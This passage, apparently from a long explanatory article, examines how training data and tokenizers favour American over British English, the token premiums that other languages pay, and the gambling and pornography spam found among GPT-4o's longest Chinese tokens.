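Suppose only two phrases remain from a short text. "On the weekend" is four times as frequent in American books, so it adds 2 × 3/5 = 1.2 to the American total. "Organise a party" is eight times as frequent in British books and contains a listed word, so it adds 3 × 7/9 × 1.5 = 3.5 to the British total. The American score is 1.2 / (1.2 + 3.5) = 0.26, so the text counts as British.

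On 1,500 short news passages, half from HuffPost's US section and half from the BBC's pages on England, DIALIGN identified the right country 93.18% of the time. If its published error rates treat American as the positive class, they imply that it labelled about 10% of the British passages as American and about 4% of the American ones as British. The two outlets also differ in style and subject. DIALIGN removes names but not topics, so a phrase about health insurance or college sports could make a British writer's text look American.

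### Training data

American forms are more common than British ones in all six pretraining corpora that Nayeem and Rafiei examined. The table gives the American share as a percentage. The last column shows how many of the 10,000 documents sampled from each corpus DIALIGN classed as American.

| Corpus | Spelling pairs | Vocabulary pairs | DIALIGN |
|---|---|---|---|
| BookCorpus (novels) | 86.8 | 75.0 | 79.9 |
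| Wikipedia | 72.9 | 61.4 | 72.2 |
| C4 (web) | 75.1 | 67.0 | 73.7 |
| RefinedWeb (web) | 77.3 | 68.4 | 74.0 |
| RedPajama (mixed) | 76.0 | 66.1 | 72.4 |
| Dolma (mixed) | 77.3 | 67.8 | 75.1 |

They also examined 21 public datasets for post-training, the stage in which developers teach a pretrained model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. These contain 28.9 million occurrences of the listed words, and 76.17% are American. American forms are the majority in every dataset, from 65.29% in a set written by employees of the software company Databricks to 89.72% in WizardLM Evol-Instruct, which a language model generated. Developers who train on the output of earlier models may therefore pass on those models' spelling.

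Whether American English is overrepresented depends on the comparison. Nayeem and Rafiei tested whether the split differed from an even one, but the United States has about five times as many people as the United Kingdom, so a proportional sample of writing from the two countries would also be mostly American. The American share looks too high if the comparison includes India, Nigeria, Australia and other countries where schools and newspapers largely follow British conventions.

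### How tokenizers split British words

The next table shows how many more tokens the British forms take than the American ones, on average, in nine tokenizers.

| Tokenizer | Vocabulary size | British spellings | British vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100,000 | +4.8% | +16.3% |
| GPT-4o | 200,000 | +4.5% | +16.3% |
| Llama-3.3 | 128,000 | +4.8% | +15.9% |
| Gemma-3 | 262,000 | +5.4% | +16.3% |
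| DeepSeek-V3 | 128,000 | +3.3% | +12.7% |
| Mistral-Small | 131,000 | +2.9% | +13.9% |
| StableLM-2 | 100,000 | +4.8% | +16.3% |
| Velvet-2B | 127,000 | −0.7% | +13.3% |
| Falcon3 | 131,000 | +4.9% | +18.7% |

Frequency, the usual explanation for the gap in token counts between American and British forms, can't be the only cause. Tokenizers keep frequent strings whole, and American forms are more frequent, but the American share of the training data is larger for spelling than for vocabulary, while the token gap is much larger for vocabulary. The two spellings of a word share most of their letters, and often most of their tokens, which limits how much their token counts can differ. Word length also plays a part. "Colour", "traveller" and "catalogue" are longer than their American forms, so some of them might take more tokens even if both spellings were equally common.

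A larger vocabulary doesn't necessarily close the gap. GPT-4o's vocabulary is twice the size of GPT-4's, and its average for the vocabulary pairs fell from 2.27 to 2.21 tokens for American words and from 2.64 to 2.57 for British ones, so the gap stayed at 16.3%. Gemma-3 has the largest vocabulary of the nine and the largest gap in spelling. Individual British words do benefit from a larger vocabulary. In *Tokenization is Sensitive to Language Variation* (2025), Wegmann, Nguyen and Jurgens built English tokenizers of several sizes, and "jumper", the British word for a sweater, became a single token only when the vocabulary reached 64,000 entries. But the additional entries also go to American words, code and other languages.

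The difference in cost is small for users because most words in a normal text are the same in both countries. The listed words average more than two tokens each, far more than words in ordinary English prose, because many are uncommon and every pair counts equally.

Some of the nine tokenizers share an origin, so they are not nine independent pieces of evidence. StableLM-2 comes from Stability AI, a company based in London, but its tokenizer splits every word on both lists exactly as GPT-4's does. All 100,256 ordinary tokens in GPT-4's vocabulary have the same ID numbers in StableLM-2's. The *Stable LM 2 1.6B Technical Report* (2024) explains that the developers took OpenAI's vocabulary and added special tokens for code and a different treatment of digits. They chose it partly because it represents code and languages other than English compactly. They did not list British spelling among their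 reasons, but the model inherited the American company's treatment of it. A model's country of origin is therefore a poor guide to where its tokenizer came from. The tokenizer of Llama-3.3 also derives from OpenAI's and splits 99% of the listed words in the same way.

### Sentences with equal token counts

British spellings could be less probable simply because they take more tokens. To rule this out, Nayeem and Rafiei put spelling pairs into short sentences such as "The word is colour" and kept only those in which both versions have the same number of tokens. This is the same idea as matching first names on token count. They then compared the average loss per token. When both sentences have *n* tokens, the difference is

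gap = (1/*n*) log [ *P*(American sentence) / *P*(British sentence) ],

which is positive if the model finds the American version more probable.

They tested ten models with one to eight billion parameters, a pretrained and a post-trained version from each of five families. The gap ranged from 0.19 to 0.30 in the pretrained versions and from 0.23 to 0.42 in the post-trained ones, and it was larger after post-training in every family.

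Uneven data alone could produce a gap of roughly this size, even if the tokenizer had no effect. If the training text contains the American spelling three times as often as the British one, a model that has learned this proportion will make the American sentence three times as probable. The difference in log probability is the natural logarithm of 3, or 1.10. In a six-token sentence, that is 0.18 per token, close to the smallest gap in the pretrained models. This calculation is rough because the proportion differs from word to word.

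The test doesn't rule out a contribution from the tokenizer, however, because two spellings can have the same number of tokens without those tokens being equally common. Suppose a tokenizer splits "organize" into "organ" and "ize", and "organise" into "organ" and "ise". Both take two tokens, but the model has been trained on many more examples of "ize". The British ending may also appear in more unrelated words, such as "noise" and "promise", which could make its representation less useful for handling words like "organise". The test also leaves out pairs in which the British spelling takes more tokens, where the tokenizer would be most likely to do harm.

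In every model, the British version had the higher loss in 100% of the sentence pairs. This is surprising because "esthetic" and "dialog" are uncommon even in American writing, though the researchers' selection may have removed such pairs. The number of sentence pairs is also hard to explain. The test kept 1,008 for Llama and 2,350 for StableLM, but the two tokenizers split nearly all the listed words identically, so it should have kept nearly the same pairs for both. Falcon3 also has exactly 2,350, although its tokenizer agrees with StableLM's on only about 59% of the words. The filter for equal token counts may not have worked as intended for StableLM and Falcon3. The other three model families give the same result, so the main finding doesn't depend on these two.

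The sentences also don't indicate which country the writer comes from, so the more common spelling is a reasonable guess. Switching to American spelling in the middle of a British text would be a more serious fault. Nielsen, Kirov and Roark (2023), in *Spelling convention sensitivity in neural language models*, tested this with T5, an older Google model. T5 tended to keep to one convention with real words, but not with invented words that followed British or American patterns. After further training on artificial text with a corrected balance, it was only somewhat sensitive to consistency.

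### What the models write

For the last stage, Nayeem and Rafiei asked ten models 300 questions from Google searches and 300 from a Reddit forum where people request simple explanations. None of the questions contained a listed word. The models had to answer each question in about 50 words, once in "English" and once in "British English (en-GB)". The models date from 2024 or 2025 and are well behind the best models of late 2026. The table gives the percentage of answers that DIALIGN classed as American.

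| Model | Year | Search: English | Search: British English | Reddit: English | Reddit: British English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 79.0 | 45.3 | 77.0 | 34.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2025 | 76.0 | 51.0 | 75.3 | 42.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 75.7 | 42.3 | 73.3 | 37.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2024 | 74.7 | 47.3 | 69.0 | 30.0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 2025 | 69.3 | 45.7 | 68.3 | 38.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 74.7 | 41.7 | 73.3 | 40.5 |
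| Mistral-Small-24B | 2025 | 73.7 | 48.0 | 72.3 | 38.7 |
| StableLM-2-1.6B | 2024 | 74.0 | 69.7 | 73.3 | 67.0 |
| Velvet-2B | 2025 | 72.9 | 69.3 | 71.0 | 67.7 |
| Falcon3-7B | 2024 | 73.7 | 66.0 | 66.0 | 63.3 |

Velvet, a small Italian model whose tokenizer does not favor American spelling, is the most informative case for the tokenizer's role. About 73% of its answers to the search questions were still American, much like those of the other models. A model can therefore write mostly American English even if its tokenizer does not make American spellings shorter. However, Velvet is only one model, and its tokenizer still uses fewer tokens for American vocabulary, which DIALIGN also takes into account.

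Llama-3.3 and StableLM-2 split almost all the listed words in the same way. On the search questions, Llama went from 75% American by default to 47% when asked for British English, while StableLM went only from 74% to 70%. The tokenizer can't explain that difference. Llama is more than 40 times larger and probably much better at following instructions. The other two small models also barely responded to the request.

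The figures of 66% to 79% are not the share of answers with American spelling. The researchers had the software pick the most probable token at every step, so, as in the example of toast and idli, a preference of three to one in the training text should produce the American spelling almost every time, unless the context points to Britain. The measured figures are closer to the share of American documents in the training corpora, probably because many 50-word answers contain few words that differ between the two countries. DIALIGN then has to decide on weak evidence, including phrases that are common in American books because of their topic.

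The same weakness could have inflated the American share when the models were asked for British English. DIALIGN's error rate on news passages is too low to explain a share of 45%, but encyclopaedic answers may be harder to classify than news. Using DIALIGN to score British people's answers to the same questions would show how low the American share can realistically go.

Nayeem and Rafiei found the same tendency in the data, the tokenizers, the probabilities and the output, but they did not change any of these stages experimentally. Their results fit either an effect that passes from one stage to the next or one in which the data affects each stage separately. Nayeem and Rafiei acknowledge that finding the causes would require retraining models with rebalanced data or a different tokenizer.

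### African American, Indian and Singaporean English

Wegmann and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind, but on other varieties of English. They trained small BERT models on the same text and changed only the tokenizer. They then tested the models on questions about sentiment and meaning in standard American English, and on versions of those questions converted by a set of rules into African American, Appalachian, Chicano, Indian or Singaporean English.

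| Text used to train the tokenizer | Accuracy, standard English | Accuracy, other varieties |
|---|---|---|
| Medical abstracts | 80.8% | 78.6% |
| Wikipedia | 80.7% | 79.3% |
| Tweets | 81.1% | 78.7% |

Tweets contain far more informal and regional writing than medical abstracts, but training the tokenizer on them improved accuracy on the other varieties by only 0.1 points. Vocabulary size also made little difference to the gap, since the models did about two points worse on the rewritten text at every size tested, from 500 to 128,000 entries. The rule that divides text into words before BPE starts mattered more, and the gap grew to 3.6 points without one. Apart from that extreme case, the effects of the tokenizer itself are small. However, the models had only 110 million parameters, and none of the tokenizers was built mainly from text in the varieties tested.

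African American English is severely underrepresented in training data. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to search for it in 12 pretraining corpora. The classifier flagged between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents, excluding one corpus restricted to educational text. When native speakers checked a sample of the flagged documents from C4, they found no features of the variety in more than half. Many of these were lists of search terms and rappers' names. Developers' filters add to the shortage, since most of the 16 tested were more likely to keep mainstream white American English than African American English.

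*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) compared tokenization and model performance across English dialects. Tweets in African American English took an average of 0.07 more tokens per word than versions rewritten in standard English. When it could reason step by step, GPT-5.5 answered 91.1% of reasoning questions correctly in standard English and 88.0% in African American English.

To test whether the splits caused such gaps, Yang made nine smaller models read the questions one character at a time, so that both versions were split the same way. The accuracy gap widened in five models and narrowed in four. The main cause is therefore unlikely to be how the tokenizer splits a question when someone uses the model. But Yang tested only models already trained on ordinary tokens, so the tokenizer could still have affected what they learned about each variety.

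Indian and Singaporean English provide the clearest evidence that token counts can be misleading. In rule-generated text, both took fewer tokens than standard American English, while African American, Appalachian and Chicano English took more. Yet Yang found that Singaporean English typically had 4.9 times the perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) of the standard version and Indian English 4.0 times, compared with 3.1 for African American English. This suggests that extra tokens were not the main problem. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) also reports the largest drop in performance for Singaporean English, and attributes it to a grammar that differs more from the American standard.

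Part of this difference may come from the measure. Singaporean English often leaves out words such as "the" and "is", which are easy to predict, so removing them raises the average loss per token. Bits per byte would be a fairer measure because it doesn't depend on the number of tokens. The rules may also produce combinations that no Singaporean would write, and models would then predict the text poorly because it is unnatural. Text by native speakers would avoid that problem. Measuring how much Singaporean writing a model's training data contained would help to show whether the grammar is hard for models or just unfamiliar.

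## Why the same text takes more tokens in some languages

British and American forms of a word differ in token count by about 5% to 16% on average. Between languages, the difference can be more than tenfold for the same text. To measure it, researchers use sentences that translators have put into many languages. For a language *L* and a given tokenizer, the token premium is

*P*(*L*) = Σᵢ tokens(sentence *i* in *L*) / Σᵢ tokens(sentence *i* in English).

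*The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) applies this formula to FLORES-200, a collection of about 2,000 sentences in 200 languages. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, an English sentence takes 26.09 tokens on average and its Marathi translation takes about 47.5. The premium for Marathi is therefore 47.5 / 26.09 = 1.82, or 82% more tokens for the same content.

The formula adds up each language's tokens before dividing, because averaging the ratios of individual sentences would give short sentences too much weight. Suppose two English sentences take 5 and 50 tokens and their translations take 10 and 60. The average of the two ratios is (2 + 1.2) / 2 = 1.6, but the full translation takes 70 tokens against 55 for the English, a premium of only 1.27.

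The ratio of two languages' fertilities (tokens per word) differs from the premium because languages pack different amounts of meaning into a word. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (Arnett, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a single Inuktitut word that means "They wanted to catch a walrus". If a tokenizer cut that word into six pieces and kept the six English words whole, Inuktitut would have six times the fertility of English but a premium of only 1, because both sentences would take six tokens. *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) calls the ratio of fertilities a premium and reports values of 7.4 for Amharic and 8.9 for text in N'Ko, a West African script, with GPT-5's tokenizer. This ratio overstates the premium for any language that uses fewer, longer words than English.

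### Premiums from 2023 to 2026

Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues introduced the measure in *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (2023). With GPT-4's tokenizer, premiums ranged from about 1.5 for Portuguese to 15 for Shan, a language of Myanmar. One Shan word for "you" took nine tokens. English also took few tokens with tokenizers made for other languages. A French tokenizer needed fewer tokens for English than for Catalan, which is much closer to French, and a tokenizer for 16 Indian languages needed the fewest for English. Petrov and colleagues suggest that this is because documents in other languages contain so much English. In *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (2023), Ahia, Kumar and colleagues found that languages with their own scripts, such as Telugu and Georgian, took up to five times as many tokens as languages in the Latin script. They also calculated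 what this cost users.

In *Inherited Weights*, Câmara (2026) counted the tokens in 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 31 languages, using seven tokenizers released in 2023 and 2024. The table gives the premiums for ten of the languages.

| Language | GPT-4 | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 1.47 | 1.35 | 1.15 |
| Chinese | 1.70 | 0.84 | 1.13 |
| Swahili | 1.98 | 1.97 | 1.42 |
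| Hindi | 5.41 | 2.97 | 1.53 |
| Guarani | 2.53 | 2.37 | 2.11 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 2.16 | 2.18 | 2.13 |
| Tamil | 9.55 | 3.63 | 2.31 |
| Yoruba | 4.63 | 4.49 | 3.14 |
| Vietnamese | 4.45 | 4.07 | 3.56 |
| Amharic | 9.99 | 7.69 | 6.76 |

GPT-4o's tokenizer, which OpenAI also uses for GPT-5, removed most of the extra tokens that Hindi text needed, but only about a third of those for Amharic and Yoruba.

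Some of these figures reflect the text more than the tokenizer. Petrov and colleagues had measured a premium of only 2.45 for Vietnamese with GPT-4's tokenizer. Many accents in the Vietnamese declaration are probably stored as separate characters, since the premium was just 1.47 with Qwen 2.5's tokenizer, which joins letters and accents before it splits the text. Nigerian Pidgin has almost the same premium with every tokenizer, which suggests that its translation is longer than the original. Even two Portuguese translations of the declaration had different premiums, 1.15 and 1.22.

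Câmara measures each language's token premium relative to the same tokenizer's English count, so a tokenizer that splits English into more pieces has lower premiums for every other language, even if it is no better at those languages. This weakens Câmara's claim that the tokenizer of Tucano, a Brazilian model, is more efficient than the other six for 11 of 13 Latin-script languages of the Global South. The premium for Guarani, for example, is 1.61 with Tucano and at least 2.11 with the rest. But Tucano handles English badly, using about 56% more tokens for the English text than for the Portuguese one.

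To avoid this problem, Arimbur and colleagues also divided every count by GPT-4o's English count in their audit of nine tokenizers and all 25 combinations of Indian language and script in FLORES-200. For the Indian model Sarvam-1, the Marathi premium was 1.07 relative to its own English count but 1.25 relative to GPT-4o's. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, the premium was 1.57 for Hindi, 1.72 for Bengali, 5.01 for Odia and 13.72 for Santali, which has its own script. Mizo uses the Latin alphabet, but its premium was between 1.8 and 2.1 with every tokenizer.

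Most European languages have lower premiums. In *The Invisible Language Tax*, Serval (2026) tested seven current tokenizers on translated news. French took 31% to 58% more tokens than English, while Chinese ranged from 5% fewer to 40% more. Because premiums are relative to English on the same tokenizer, they don't show how token counts differ between companies. The tokenizer of recent Claude models had a fairly typical French premium of 45%, but it used 84,000 tokens for the English text, compared with 52,000 to 54,000 for the others. A model with a lower price per token can therefore cost more to use on the same document.

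*The Tokenizer Tax Across 24 European Languages* (Ovcharov, 2026) measured fertility, the number of tokens per word, averaged over six tokenizers. It ranged from 1.23 in English to about 3.1 in Greek and Maltese. The tokenizer made a large difference, with Greek at 2.29 for Llama 4 Maverick and 5.73 for Qwen3. Ukrainian averaged 2.66, compared with 2.25 for Polish, which has similarly complex grammar. Ovcharov attributes this gap to a shortage of Ukrainian training text, a plausible explanation that the study did not test.

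Câmara, Serval and Arimbur and colleagues all develop their own tokenizers, so they have an interest in showing that existing ones do badly. But most of the tokenizers they tested are public, so anyone can repeat the counts.

### Characters, bytes and merges

A premium is the product of three ratios:

premium = (characters in *L* / characters in English) × (bytes per character in *L* / bytes per character in English) × (bytes per token in English / bytes per token in *L*).

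The first ratio depends on the language, its spelling and the translation. The second depends on the script, because the standard encoding uses fewer bytes for basic Latin letters than for other characters. The third depends on how many of the tokenizer's merges suit the language. Petrov and colleagues also counted tokens for CANINE, a model that reads one character at a time, and ByT5, which reads one byte at a time. Their figures make it possible to calculate all three ratios for GPT-4's tokenizer.

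| Language | Characters | Bytes per character | Bytes per token (English ÷ *L*) | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 1.18 | 1.01 | 1.38 | 1.64 |
| Chinese | 0.34 | 2.74 | 2.05 | 1.91 |
| Tumbuka | 1.30 | 1.02 | 1.95 | 2.57 |
| Bulgarian | 1.04 | 1.82 | 1.40 | 2.64 |
| Arabic | 0.88 | 1.82 | 1.90 | 3.04 |
| Burmese | 1.24 | 2.83 | 3.33 | 11.70 |
| Shan | 1.42 | 2.77 | 3.82 | 15.05 |

Chinese needs only a third as many characters as English, but each takes three bytes, so the same text is roughly as many bytes in both languages. Shan does badly on all three ratios. It writes vowels and tones as separate signs, each sign takes three bytes, and the tokenizer has few merges that would join those bytes. Tumbuka, a language of Malawi and Zambia, uses the Latin alphabet, so its premium comes from longer text and a lack of suitable merges.

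The three ratios are not independent causes, since a three-byte character takes no more tokens than a one-byte letter if the vocabulary has a token for it. Arimbur and colleagues tested the effect of script with sentences in 12 South Asian languages that native speakers had also written out in Latin letters. With GPT-4's tokenizer, the Latin version took 25% to 53% as many tokens as the original. With GPT-4o's, it took 90% to 110% as many for most of the languages. The language and content were the same in both versions, so the script itself added many tokens with the older tokenizer, and the newer vocabulary removed most of that increase.

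### What remains with equal training data

Serval isolated the effect of the tokenizer's training data by training tokenizers on English and French speeches from the European Parliament. It kept the algorithm, vocabulary size and amount of text fixed and varied only the French share. Without any French text, the French premium was about 1.8. With 25% French, it fell to 1.17. Raising the share from 25% to 75% reduced the number of French tokens by only another 2.3% and increased the number of English tokens by 3.8%. With French text alone, the premium was about 0.75, mainly because English needed so many more tokens.

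The same text can take more tokens in some languages even when the tokenizer is trained on equal amounts of text in each. Ahia and colleagues trained tokenizers on translations of the same text in languages with different scripts, and token counts still differed between languages at every vocabulary size they tested, from 5,000 to 50,000.

Arnett, Chang and colleagues tested this on a much larger scale by training about 7,000 tokenizers, each on one of 97 languages. Each tokenizer was trained on 300 megabytes of text, except for some where the researchers adjusted the amount for how many bytes the language needs to express the same content. This adjustment made no significant difference. The number of tokens needed for the FLORES-200 sentences still varied widely between languages, so the unequal shares of languages in a multilingual tokenizer's training data can't be the only cause of premiums.

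The best single predictor of a language's token count was how much of its vocabulary also appeared in the test sentences, which explained 24% of the variation. To test whether less suitable training text was raising some languages' counts, the researchers retrained the tokenizers of seven high-count languages on translated text that matched its English counterpart in content. The counts fell by only about 1%, so most of that correlation was not causal.

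The share of spaces in the text mattered more, explaining 16% of the variation. Most tokenizers never merge across a space, so a language with many spaces in a sentence needs at least one token for each stretch of text between them, however large the vocabulary. Vietnamese, for example, puts a space between syllables. When Arnett and colleagues allowed merges across spaces, so that a common phrase could become one token, the average token count fell and the differences between languages shrank at every vocabulary size.

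A larger vocabulary reduced the token count in every language but did not significantly narrow the differences between languages. Choosing a separate vocabulary size for each language to reach a common token count reduced the variance between languages to 15% of the comparison group's. The true improvement may be smaller. The degrees of freedom in the statistical test imply that the comparison group had 388 tokenizers, or four for each language. The group therefore probably mixed several vocabulary sizes, which would increase its variance.

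After these changes, the length of the text in each language and the number of bytes per character still had a significant effect. Word formation seems to matter less than would be expected from fertility figures, since the token counts Arnett and Bergen compared were only slightly higher for agglutinative languages than for fusional languages.

### What the extra tokens cost

Most companies charge for access to their models by the token. Arimbur and colleagues give the example of a customer-service bot that handles 100,000 chats a month, each with 800 tokens of input and 400 of output in English. With GPT-4o, which costs $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the bot would cost $600 a month in English, about $1,090 in Marathi and about $3,000 in Odia. The Marathi and Odia figures assume that support chats have the same premium as FLORES-200 and that any fixed instructions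 are also in the user's language. The choice of model can affect the cost more than the premium does, since the English bot costs 16 times as much with GPT-4o as with the Indian model Sarvam 105B.

Price thresholds can increase the cost difference in long conversations. Serval simulated an assistant that adds 5,000 tokens per turn in English and sends the whole conversation to the model each time. Google doubles the input price of Gemini 3.1 Pro for prompts above 200,000 tokens. If French takes 1.41 times as many tokens as English, a French conversation crosses that limit at turn 29 and an English one at turn 41. From turn 29 to turn 40, each French turn costs 2.8 times as much as the English one (2 × 1.41).

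The premium also makes answers slower, because a model writes one token at a time. At 50 tokens a second, a 200-token English answer takes four seconds, and the same answer in Odia takes about 20. Models read faster than they write because they process many input tokens at once. When Petrov and colleagues timed RoBERTa on the FLORES-200 sentences, Shan took nearly 19 times as many tokens as English but only about twice as long.

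Doubling the number of tokens in the training text roughly doubles the computation needed for pretraining, because developers cut the text into blocks of fixed length, and twice as many tokens fill twice as many blocks. Lundin and colleagues argue that training would take four times the computation, because the computation for the attention step, in which a model compares the tokens in a text with one another, grows with the square of the text's length. Their estimate is too high for pretraining because the length of each block stays the same.

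A model can also process only a limited number of tokens at once. Roy, Roy and Patel (2026), in *Measuring the Tokenization Premium*, counted tokens in 120 pieces of programming help for beginners. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, Bengali took 1.56 times as many tokens as English, so a limit of 128,000 tokens holds only as much Bengali text as would take 82,000 tokens in English (128,000 / 1.56). For Yoruba, the equivalent was 54,000 tokens, though that text was a machine translation.

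A higher premium also means less content in the same number of training tokens. If a developer trains on a billion tokens in each language, the billion tokens in a language with a premium of 3 contain only as much content as 333 million tokens of English.

### Whether a high premium makes a model worse

The correlation that Lundin and colleagues found in 16 African languages can't separate the effect of fertility from that of the amount of training text, but their results for two DeepSeek models help. V3 and R1 share a tokenizer, so every language has the same premium in both. R1, which reasons step by step before it answers, averaged 67.1% in the African languages, compared with 54.0% for V3. In English, R1 scored 90.0% and V3 scored 88.4%, so the gap between English and the African languages shrank from 34 points in V3 to 23 in R1. This suggests that later training can remove a good part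 of the gap, though high token counts may still contribute to what remains.

Arnett and Bergen tested three explanations for why models predict agglutinative languages less well than fusional ones. One was that tokenizers cut words in the wrong places, for example into "boo" and "ks" instead of "book" and "s". But across 22 languages, they found that the cuts were more accurate in agglutinative languages, falling on the boundary between a word's parts 66% of the time, compared with 53% in fusional ones. Languages with more accurate cuts also didn't have lower prediction error.

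The second explanation was tokenization quality, measured by token counts and by how evenly each tokenizer uses its vocabulary. Token counts showed no link with prediction error, and evenness of vocabulary use explained only about 3% of the variation. That left the third explanation, the amount of training data.

These results make it unlikely that token counts are the main cause of the gap, but they don't show that token counts are harmless. Even in models trained on text scaled to each language's byte needs, average perplexity was 8% higher for agglutinative languages (143.6 compared with 132.6), though the difference was not statistically significant. Perplexity is also calculated from the average loss per token, so splitting a text into more tokens can lower it. If the total loss on a text is 100, the loss per token is 5 with 20 tokens and 2.5 with 40. A model that predicts a heavily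 split language badly can therefore seem to do well. Comparing the total loss on translations of the same text would avoid this problem.

*The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), a research review, also concludes that the gap becomes much smaller once languages have comparable amounts of text and vocabulary. It gives more weight than Arnett and Bergen do to where tokenizers split words, citing several studies in which splitting words between their parts improved results.

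When a language needs more tokens for the same text, less fits in a prompt, and this can make a model perform worse. Ahia and colleagues tested ChatGPT when its limit was 4,096 tokens. It did better in most languages when the prompt included worked examples, but most summarization tasks in Telugu and Amharic left no room for even one. The effect depends on the model. Examples didn't help BLOOMZ, a version of BLOOM that follows instructions. With limits of 128,000 tokens or more, running out of room is now mainly a problem for long documents and conversations.

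### Ways to reduce the premium

The most direct remedy is to give more of the vocabulary to languages with high premiums, and English can spare some of its share. Petrov and colleagues calculated that English text would become only 10% longer if GPT-4's tokenizer kept a third of its vocabulary. (Experiments that varied the vocabulary for rarer languages come later, with the 54 tokenizers.)

The Indian model Sarvam-30B shows how much a different allocation can achieve. Its premium is 1.43 for Odia and 1.81 for Santali, compared with 5.01 and 13.72 for GPT-4o, and it takes only 1% more tokens for English. But its vocabulary has little room for Sinhala, the main language of neighbouring Sri Lanka. Arimbur and colleagues found that Sinhala text takes almost seven times as many tokens in its own script as in Latin letters. Serval's tokenizer, designed for French, had a similar limitation. It used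 11.5% fewer tokens for French text than the tokenizer of the French company Mistral, but 30% more for Spanish and 38% more for German.

Parity-aware BPE changes the algorithm to make token counts more equal across languages. It favours merges that help the languages with the longest token sequences, instead of always merging the most frequent pair. Suppose Shan has the longest sequences, and the next merge could save 10,000 tokens in the English part of the training text or 200 in the Shan part. Ordinary BPE would choose the English merge, while a rule that always helps the language with the longest sequences would choose the Shan one.

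Petrov and colleagues had proposed a similar method, which trains a separate tokenizer for each language and then builds a shared vocabulary by repeatedly adding the most common token of whichever language has the highest premium. Arnett and colleagues expect this to work only if the separate tokenizers have different vocabulary sizes.

Reducing the number of tokens a language needs doesn't always bring it closer to parity with English. While Serval was improving the French tokenizer, both languages came to need fewer tokens, but the ratio of French to English tokens for the same text rose from 1.18 to 1.20 because the English count fell by a larger proportion.

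Byte-level models such as ByT5 have no learned vocabulary. This lowers the premium for Shan from 15 to 3.9 and for Burmese from 11.7 to 3.5, but much of the drop comes from English taking more tokens, since every letter and space becomes one. CANINE processes whole characters instead, which lowers the premium for Shan further to 1.4, but Chinese then takes only a third as many tokens as English.

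Researchers have proposed several ways to make byte encoding fairer across languages. *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* (2026) proposes switching between two standard encodings, UTF-8 and UTF-16, depending on the script. UTF-16 uses two bytes for most characters that take three in UTF-8, so it could save up to a third of the bytes in Shan or Burmese. Arnett and colleagues describe two other methods. MYTE assigns short codes to common word parts, which makes encoded text lengths much more equal across languages but requires a dictionary of those parts. MAGNET uses a separate component for each script to learn where to divide the text, then combines the bytes in each segment before the main model processes them.

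Existing models are harder to fix because they have learned nothing about new tokens and need further training to use them. Serval added 24,269 French tokens to Qwen3's tokenizer, but this lowered the French premium only from 1.56 to 1.43.

### Cultures that share a language

A premium measures inequality between languages, and only indirectly between cultures, because it compares translations of the same text, which describe the same places, people and customs. The premium doesn't apply when someone in Lagos writes to a model in English, even about Yoruba food, but it applies in full when the same person writes in Yoruba about London.

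The subject of the text can still affect the measurement. Petrov and colleagues note that FLORES-200 contains many English names and institutions, which may favour English. A tokenizer is likely to keep "Washington" whole in English but split its Shan spelling into many pieces. Sentences about Shan State might give Shan a lower premium, because the English translation would contain the rare names. Researchers could test this by writing half the sentences in each language, about local subjects, translating them into the other, and calculating a separate premium for each half.

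## Spam phrases in GPT-4o's Chinese vocabulary

GPT-4o's tokenizer uses fewer tokens for Chinese text than GPT-4's. Its larger vocabulary has more Chinese entries, but many of the longest are advertising phrases from gambling and pornography websites.

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. The next day Tianle Cai, a doctoral student at Princeton, listed the 100 longest Chinese tokens in its public vocabulary. According to MIT Technology Review's *GPT-4o's Chinese token-training data is polluted by spam and porn websites* (2024), only three were phrases people would use in everyday conversation. The rest came from gambling and pornography, and the longest was an ad for free Japanese porn videos. GPT-4's longest Chinese tokens were ordinary terms such as "life cycles". Deedy Das, an investor who speaks Hindi and Bengali, found no such problem in those languages, where the long tokens included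 "Narendra", "Pakistan" and "university". OpenAI did not answer the magazine's questions.

### How many Chinese tokens are spam

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, labelled the Chinese tokens by hand. The characters alone often don't show what a phrase refers to. "Green grass", for example, is also the name of a pornographic app. The twelve labellers, all native speakers, searched Google for any phrase they were unsure about and checked whether at least three of the first five results were pornography or gambling. The table gives their counts for tokens of more than two characters.

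| Category | Example | Tokens | Share of long Chinese tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | "everyday lottery" | 459 | 27.7% |
| Pornography | "green grass" | 219 | 13.2% |
| Online video | "watch online" | 47 | 2.8% |
| Odd phrases | "leave something for the master" | 34 | 2.1% |
| Unofficial game servers | "legend private server" | 14 | 0.8% |
| Total | | 773 | 46.6% |

In the paper's abstract, pornography and gambling make up "more than 23%" of long tokens, although the table's figures add up to 41%. The lower figure probably comes from a larger set of 3,920 labelled tokens, of which 912, or 23%, fall into one of the five categories. That set seems to include two-character tokens, most of which are ordinary words. The share of spam rises with length, from 23% of the larger set to 47% of tokens with three or more characters and 97% of the 100 longest. Ordinary writing rarely repeats the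 same ten-character sequence, but advertisements do, so a list of the longest tokens exaggerates how much of the training text was spam.

Other vocabularies have far fewer spam phrases. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to label tokens and found 17 such phrases among roughly 10,000 long Chinese tokens in DeepSeek-V3's vocabulary, and 48 among about 4,800 in Qwen's. Even these counts are too high, since they include phrases such as "sexual disease" and "play game".

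### How spam becomes a token

Spammers insert the same phrases into huge numbers of web pages, sometimes on legitimate sites, to make search engines list them. On one Chinese news page in the web corpus mC4, Zhang and colleagues found the name of a lottery game 67 times, above and below an ordinary article. BPE counts every occurrence, so 67 repeats on one page count as much as one mention on each of 67 pages.

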